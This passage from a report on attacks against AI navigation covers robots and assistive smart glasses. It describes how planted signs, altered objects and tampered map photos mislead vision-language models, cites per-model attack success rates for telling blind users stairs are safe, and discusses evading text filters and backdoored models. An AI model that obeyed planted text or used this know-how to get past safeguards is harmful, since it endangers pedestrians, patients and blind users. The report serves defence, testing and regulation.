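| Reminder prompt | Instruction channel | Measured: 75% to 68.8% on NavGPT |
| Signed map photos | Stored map | Design argument |
| Access control | Stored map, camera stream, instruction channel | Mostly design argument |
| Checks on model origin | Training data, finished model | Design argument |
| Position and geometry checks | Stored map, some altered objects | Design argument |
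| Forbidden zones | Any | Design argument |
| Independent collision avoidance | Any | Design argument |

Digital signatures are the most direct defence against the attack on LM-Nav. The operator uses a secret key to produce a code from each photo, and the robot checks the code with a matching public key. An intruder who lacks the secret key can't recompute the code, as they could with a plain checksum. The signature should also cover the photo's position and the map's version, or an intruder could swap two genuine photos or restore an old map. Like checksums, signatures don't help if someone altered the photo before the operator signed it.

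Access control limits who can change the map, the instructions or the robot's software. It can also limit what outsiders learn from the model. Hiding the model's action probabilities would weaken AdvNav's search, since most of its advantage over random search came from them, but wouldn't stop it.

Checking a model's origin means confirming who trained it and that nobody has changed the file since. This protects against tampered copies, but a dishonest developer can still sign a model that contains a backdoor. The check also doesn't show whether an honest developer used poisoned data.

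Position checks compare the planner's choices with facts from another source. If the operator keeps a list of fire hydrant locations, the planner can use the map's GPS data to reject a "fire hydrant" on a lawn far from any listed location. This works for hydrants and buildings, but not for trailers and trucks, which can move and also appear in LM-Nav's instructions. The planner could also check whether a landmark is visible in photos from neighbouring places, as a real one usually should be, so an attacker would have to alter several photos consistently. A depth sensor could check the shape of a chair that the model labels as a table, though Xie and colleagues altered depth data as well as colours.

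Forbidden zones limit the damage whatever the cause. If the operator removes the places near a loading dock from LM-Nav's map, no altered photo can make the planner choose a route through them. An attacker could still send the robot to any place that remains. A robot that moves freely must also track its position to stay out of a zone, so its position should come from something other than the photos an attacker may have altered.

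Collision avoidance can override the planner. If a sign leads GPT-4o to direct a small vehicle towards an obstacle, as in Burbano and colleagues' test, a laser scanner with direct control of the brakes will probably stop the vehicle, because the sign's text doesn't affect the scanner's distance measurements. The scanner wouldn't keep a robot out of the wrong room if the route there were clear, and one pointed only straight ahead may miss stairs going down.

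The layer also has to be independent in practice. In Robostral Navigate, the small network that plans the robot's immediate path uses the same camera as the large model that chooses where to go. A patch or a dirty lens could affect both, so a second network using the same camera is a weaker safeguard than a separate sensor.

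## What do these attacks mean for robots that work near people?

An attack on HAMT or LM-Nav threatens people on a pavement only if a robot there chooses its route in a similar way. Delivery companies that explain how their robots navigate mostly describe maps, several kinds of sensor and fixed rules. Some have begun to add vision-language models, but usually not to choose the destination or route.

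### What robots in service use these models for

In *Context is king*, Nefedov (2026) describes the system at Avride, where he heads autonomous delivery. Hundreds of the company's robots work in cities every day, processing their sensor data on board. About every five seconds, each robot also sends a snapshot to a cloud-based vision-language model, which checks it for situations such as crime scenes or unmapped roadworks with wet cement. If the model detects one, a remote assistant gets an alert and can look at the live video.

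Nefedov says Avride doesn't use the model to drive, because delays and lost connections would make that unsafe. A planted sign therefore couldn't make the model turn the robot left. It might make the model mistake a crime scene for a film set, so that nobody received an alert, or cause so many false alerts that the staff couldn't keep up. Avride eventually wants to run the model on the robot and let it make more decisions, so these attacks could then affect more of the robot's behavior.

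Starship keeps its robots to routes it has mapped in advance, including the places where they are allowed to cross a road, according to the company's *Robots and road users* (2022). Serve Robotics uses learned models to interpret sensor data, while rule-based limits, maps and remote supervisors restrict what the robot does (Streeter, *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, 2026). Serve is now adding large general-purpose models to its navigation, according to its supplier NVIDIA in *Robotics and Edge AI*.

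Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that Coco's newest robot can use roads and cycle lanes where the law allows, at up to 13 miles (21 km) per hour. Coco's robots spend about a week mapping each new city. The company hasn't made clear whether a vision-language model influences their routes. Ottonomy claims that such models run on its delivery robots and help them reroute, but it offers no test results.

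Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, is the clearest example of a commercial robot whose path depends on a text-and-image model. McDonald and Yu, two engineers at the company, describe a detector that finds objects specified by a short text or a few pictures. Spot's planner then keeps away from a ladder, steps over a wire, or walks through a puddle only if there is no other way. The feature is available to customers with an add-on computer, who use Spot in places such as factories and substations. Given this design, an object that the detector mistook for a ladder could close a passage to the robot, and a disguised wire could trip it. Spot also builds a 3D map from depth cameras, so it doesn't depend on the detector to notice a wall.

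Diligent Robotics' Moxi 2.0 carries supplies and medicines in hospitals using what the company calls a world model, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). The article doesn't mention a vision-language model. The company is also developing a single model for navigation and handling objects. Altered objects could affect that model even if it never processes an instruction.

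Mistral AI's *Introducing Robostral Navigate* offers customers a model that follows conversational directions through a building using one ordinary camera. Mistral says this is one of the capabilities that its customers in manufacturing, delivery, logistics and hospitality request most often, but it names no customer that uses the model. The results on altered camera images and planted signs would be much more relevant to a hotel that bought this system than to a city with many Starship robots.

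A buyer of a home, warehouse or guide robot would have to ask the same question, because "AI navigation" in a brochure could mean anything from recognizing a chair to choosing the whole route.

### From a planted sign to a road accident

Suppose a delivery robot, unlike Avride's, lets a vision-language model choose its next waypoint from the camera image. An attacker puts up a false sign saying the pavement is closed and robots should use the road. What would have to go wrong for someone to get hurt?

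For the attack to work, the model has to read the sign and treat its text as true. Ling and colleagues' vehicle tests suggest that this becomes more likely as the robot gets closer. The robot's other software then has to allow it to drive on the road. If the robot may cross roads only at mapped points, the attack fails at this step. If it may drive on some roads, the software needs a way to tell whether this is one of them.

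A collision sensor won't stop the robot if the road is empty when it leaves the kerb. Human supervisors might, but at Avride's maximum speed of 8 km/h, which is 2.2 m per second, a robot travels 11 m in the five seconds between snapshots. It could cross a two-lane road without appearing in a single picture taken there. Braking takes very little of the distance. At half the acceleration of gravity, which is what Streeter gives for Serve's robots, it would stop from that speed in

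2.2² / (2 × 4.9) ≈ 0.5 m

so nearly all the delay is in noticing that something is wrong.

A car approaching at 50 km/h travels 28 m in two seconds, which Streeter gives as the upper end of people's reaction time when they are distracted. If the car then brakes as hard as the robot does, it needs another 20 m to stop. If the robot comes out from behind a parked van 30 m ahead, the driver has to swerve or hit it, and a cyclist may be in the way of the swerve. An emergency stop makes this worse if it leaves the robot in the car's lane.

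The risk depends on more than how often the sign works. In an invented example, the sign works 80% of the time, the map restriction fails 10% of the time, supervisors react too late half the time, and a car is close enough to matter in 5% of cases. Multiplied together, these rates give a dangerous encounter on one in 500 passes. Without the map restriction, it would be one in 50. If the sign stays up for 100 independent passes, even the one-in-500 risk gives an 18% chance of at least one such encounter.

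### Harms that a collision sensor can miss

Serve's safety engineering starts by defining harm as energy passing into someone's body through a collision, heat or an electric shock. This definition is useful for choosing a robot's weight, speed and brakes, but by itself it doesn't cover a robot that blocks a wheelchair ramp, because no energy reaches anyone. Serve also has other safeguards, such as limits on where its robots work.

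Some of these harms don't require redirection. To block a fire exit, an attacker only has to make the robot stop at a spot on its usual route, as HAMT often did at Yang and colleagues' recoloured objects. The table lists what an attacker would have to achieve for each harm. The safeguards are suggestions, not measured results.

| Harm | What the attack has to achieve | Can a collision sensor prevent it? | What else might |
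|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hits someone | Any dangerous movement | Usually, if it is independent | Low speed and low weight |
| The robot enters a road or restricted area | Redirection through the area, even without stopping there | Not if the way is clear | Forbidden zones with independent positioning |
| The robot blocks an exit | A stop in the wrong place | No | A rule to clear marked areas before stopping |
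| Medicine reaches a patient late | Disruption of any kind | No | An alarm when a delivery is overdue |
| The robot films a private room | Redirection past the door or inside | No | Forbidden zones, or cameras that switch off there |
| A person follows the robot or its directions into danger | A false direction or a missed warning | It may protect the robot but not the person | A second source of directions |

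For a hospital, the difference between disrupting a robot and redirecting it may matter less than it does in the research papers. Children's Hospital Los Angeles told The Robot Report that the robot Moxi had made more than 40,000 deliveries there, saving staff over 16,000 hours of carrying supplies and medicines. If staff rely on a robot this much, even one that only gets lost could delay treatment unless someone notices quickly.

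Even a brief redirection can compromise privacy, because a robot's camera can capture a room while passing its open door. Yang and colleagues' agent passed through the attacker's chosen place more often than it stopped there. Avride blurs faces and number plates before images leave the robot, which helps on a street but wouldn't hide a patient's notes on a screen.

A false detection can also affect someone who is nowhere near the robot. In April, Coco Robotics (2026) announced an arrangement in which its robots log obstacles such as badly parked scooters, and BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, warns users aloud about 10 m before they reach one. If an attacker could make the robots log roadworks that don't exist, users might take a worse route to avoid them. It is unknown whether altered objects would fool Coco's detector. The companies are considering letting users report when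 an obstacle has gone, which would also help correct false entries.

### When the person is the one redirected

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested planted text on the kind of model that smart glasses use. A blind person might ask such glasses which way the exit is, or whether it is safe to walk ahead. The attacker doesn't know the question but can guess it from the place, because people near stairs tend to ask about stairs.

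For each type of place, a language model wrote candidate texts of up to 15 words. The researchers added these texts below ordinary photos and kept the texts that misled the models most often. The digital tests used 100 photos for each of six tasks, including one with exit signs and one with stairs. For the physical tests, they printed the texts, placed them in real indoor scenes and took more than 200 photos with Meta's smart glasses.

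Their definition of success requires more than repeating a word from the sign. If the exit is on the left, the attack succeeds only if the model answers "right" and doesn't attribute this to the planted text. An answer such as "a notice says the exit is on the right" would count as a failed attack, which makes sense because mentioning the notice gives the user a reason to be careful. GPT-5.2 judged the answers.

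In the digital tests, success rates reached 96%, and the exit and stairs tasks were among the most vulnerable. The table gives the physical results, which come from bright photos taken within 2 m of the text.

| Model | Wrong exit direction | Stairs judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% | 88% |
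| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 35% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 31% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% |

Models that resisted one attack didn't always resist the other. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the wrong exit, but both called the stairs safe in 62% of cases. A developer who tested them only with exit signs would have thought they were secure.

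The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 26, so there were probably 26 photos per task. With 26 photos, a measured 100% is consistent with a true rate as low as 87%, and a measured 0% with one as high as 13%. The abstract gives 60% as the highest rate in real-world settings, which contradicts the 100% results. The 60% might be an average over tasks or viewing conditions, but the paper doesn't explain it.

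Across all six tasks, increasing the distance from 1 m to 2.5 m cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 29% on Qwen3-VL-235B and from 26% to zero on GPT-4o. Dim light and a 45-degree angle made less difference. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried Chinese and German text and ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, so that a sighted user might not notice or understand the text, though a blind user wouldn't notice ordinary ink either.

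Li, Wang and colleagues also built a filter that reads the text in an image, uses a language model to estimate how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the suspicious ones. With the filter, no model gave the wrong exit in more than 12% of cases, which suggests that the planted text caused most of the errors. An attacker who knew about the filter could try a false sign worded like a real one. The researchers acknowledge that heavy blurring could also remove useful information, which for a blind user might include the real exit sign.

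All these results are answers to photos, and no one walked a route based on them. A person with a white cane would often find the stairs despite a false answer. But a cane can't reveal that the exit is in the other direction, and in a smoky building the user might not have time to discover the mistake. Smart glasses can't physically stop the user, so the user has to act as the independent safety layer, often without being able to check the answer.

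### Faults, break-ins and manipulated perception

Delivery robots already go wrong without an attacker. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, points to robots that don't understand the rules of the road or pavement. Robots have smashed into glass bus shelters and got stuck in snow, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*. Two robots blocked each other on a Miami pavement until one backed away. Critics also complain that robots obstruct people in wheelchairs. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge of the city's programme says complaints are quite rare.

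Glass is difficult for many sensors, and snow is difficult for wheels, so none of these failures is evidence of manipulated perception. They matter here because if a robot sometimes drives into a bus shelter without interference, people may mistake an attack for an ordinary failure.

Software break-ins are a separate, better documented problem. In 2022, the security company Cynerio disclosed flaws in Aethon's TUG hospital robots that could have let an intruder steer them and look through their cameras. Aethon issued fixes. In 2024, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that intruders had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and used one to chase its owner's dog. Neither case required fooling a model with a picture or a sign.

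Manipulated perception would be harder to confirm than a software break-in. The robot's software would be intact, its access logs would be normal, and the attacker might have removed the misleading sign before anyone investigated. A lack of reported cases would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody had tried. To tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, the operator would need the camera images from the time of the wrong decision, the instruction and prompt, the map version and the exact model version. An investigator could then hide the suspicious object in the stored image and rerun the model to see whether it still makes the wrong decision.

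### What current rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, their developers must guard against attacks like these, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

But the article won't apply directly to robots regulated as machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, and only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to products in that section, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The European Commission must instead carry the relevant requirements over into machinery law.

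The two law firms differ on the deadline for this. SRD Rechtsanwälte understands that the new machinery rules must apply from 2 August 2028, while Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives that date as the deadline for adopting them. On Orrick's reading, robot makers might not have to comply until later. Orrick also reports that lawmakers narrowed the definition of "safety component". A maker could argue that the scanner and brakes are the safety components and that the model choosing the route is only for making deliveries.

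The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by other people that would create a hazardous situation, which seems to include a sign that sends a robot into traffic. It also requires that autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour not act beyond their defined task and movement space. This comes close to banning harmful redirection, but it's unclear whether it covers a model whose weights stay fixed after training.

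Glasses that guide blind people aren't machinery in the usual sense, but they may count as medical devices if the maker sells them to compensate for a disability. Medical devices are still in Section A of Annex I, so Article 15 could apply directly to the glasses if they need an outside assessment before sale.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products in general. Makers must protect data and software from unauthorized changes and deal with vulnerabilities after sale. These requirements fit the attack on LM-Nav's map photos well, but they fit an altered sofa less well because the attacker never touches the product or its data. The Digital Omnibus on AI doesn't amend this act.

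| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15, for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15, for AI in Section A products | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements carried over into machinery law | 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting of exploited vulnerabilities | 11 September 2026 |
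| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | 11 December 2027 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the two dates for Article 15, which lawmakers had postponed.

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, lists wrong autonomous decisions and navigation errors as hazards a maker must consider, but its 2014 edition came out years before robots used vision-language models. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in warehouses. A certificate for any of these standards is good evidence about brakes and emergency stops, but it doesn't establish that a planted sign can't redirect the robot.

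Many of the robots described here also work in American cities, where EU law does not apply. Next City reports that officials from different cities have been meeting to discuss rules for delivery robots, with data-sharing as a priority. A city could also use its delivery-robot permits to ask for the results of attack tests.

### Tests to demand before a robot works near people

A hospital, shop or city can ask for a trial on its own site, with staff in place of patients or the public, since it can't inspect the model's weights. The first figure to request is the redirection rate, the share of runs in which the robot reaches a place the testers chose in advance. This rate needs a baseline from the same routes without the attack, because the robot will sometimes go there anyway, as Yang and colleagues' agent did. If the attack uses a sign, some runs should have a blank sign in the same position.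 Where passing a place would do harm, testers should count a visit even if the robot doesn't stop.

Entries into forbidden areas need a separate count because success rates and SPL would not reveal that a robot had crossed a road before returning to the pavement and completing its delivery. A short trial without any entries proves little. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing none. The count should include runs in which the robot's estimate of its position is wrong, because marking a forbidden zone on the map doesn't help in those runs.

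Time to safe stop should be measured from when the robot first leaves its permitted route until it is standing somewhere harmless. A maker that reports only braking time leaves out the slowest parts, which are detecting the mistake and getting a person to respond. The buyer should ask for the slowest results as well as the average, and for results from some runs without a network connection. A robot that has stopped in a traffic lane or a fire exit hasn't reached a safe stop, so timing should continue until it moves away or someone removes it.

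The last set of runs should use attackers who know the defence. An independent team would receive a description of it, a fixed amount of time and enough access to try many inputs. If the robot filters suspicious text, for example, the team would look for false notices that the filter accepts. The team should use one set of runs to choose its best attack and new runs to measure the success rate, so that a few random failures by the robot during the search don't inflate the result.

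Tests of guide devices should track the person's actions as well as the model's output. Volunteers could use the device in a blocked-off area, with someone beside them to prevent a fall, while testers record how far each person goes in the wrong direction before noticing.

The contract should require the maker to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. Avride keeps its cloud model replaceable so it can switch to better ones, and Diligent continually updates Moxi's model with data from hospitals. In the glasses study, switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash would have cut the attack's success rate on stairs from 88% to zero but raised it on exit directions from 23% to 54%.
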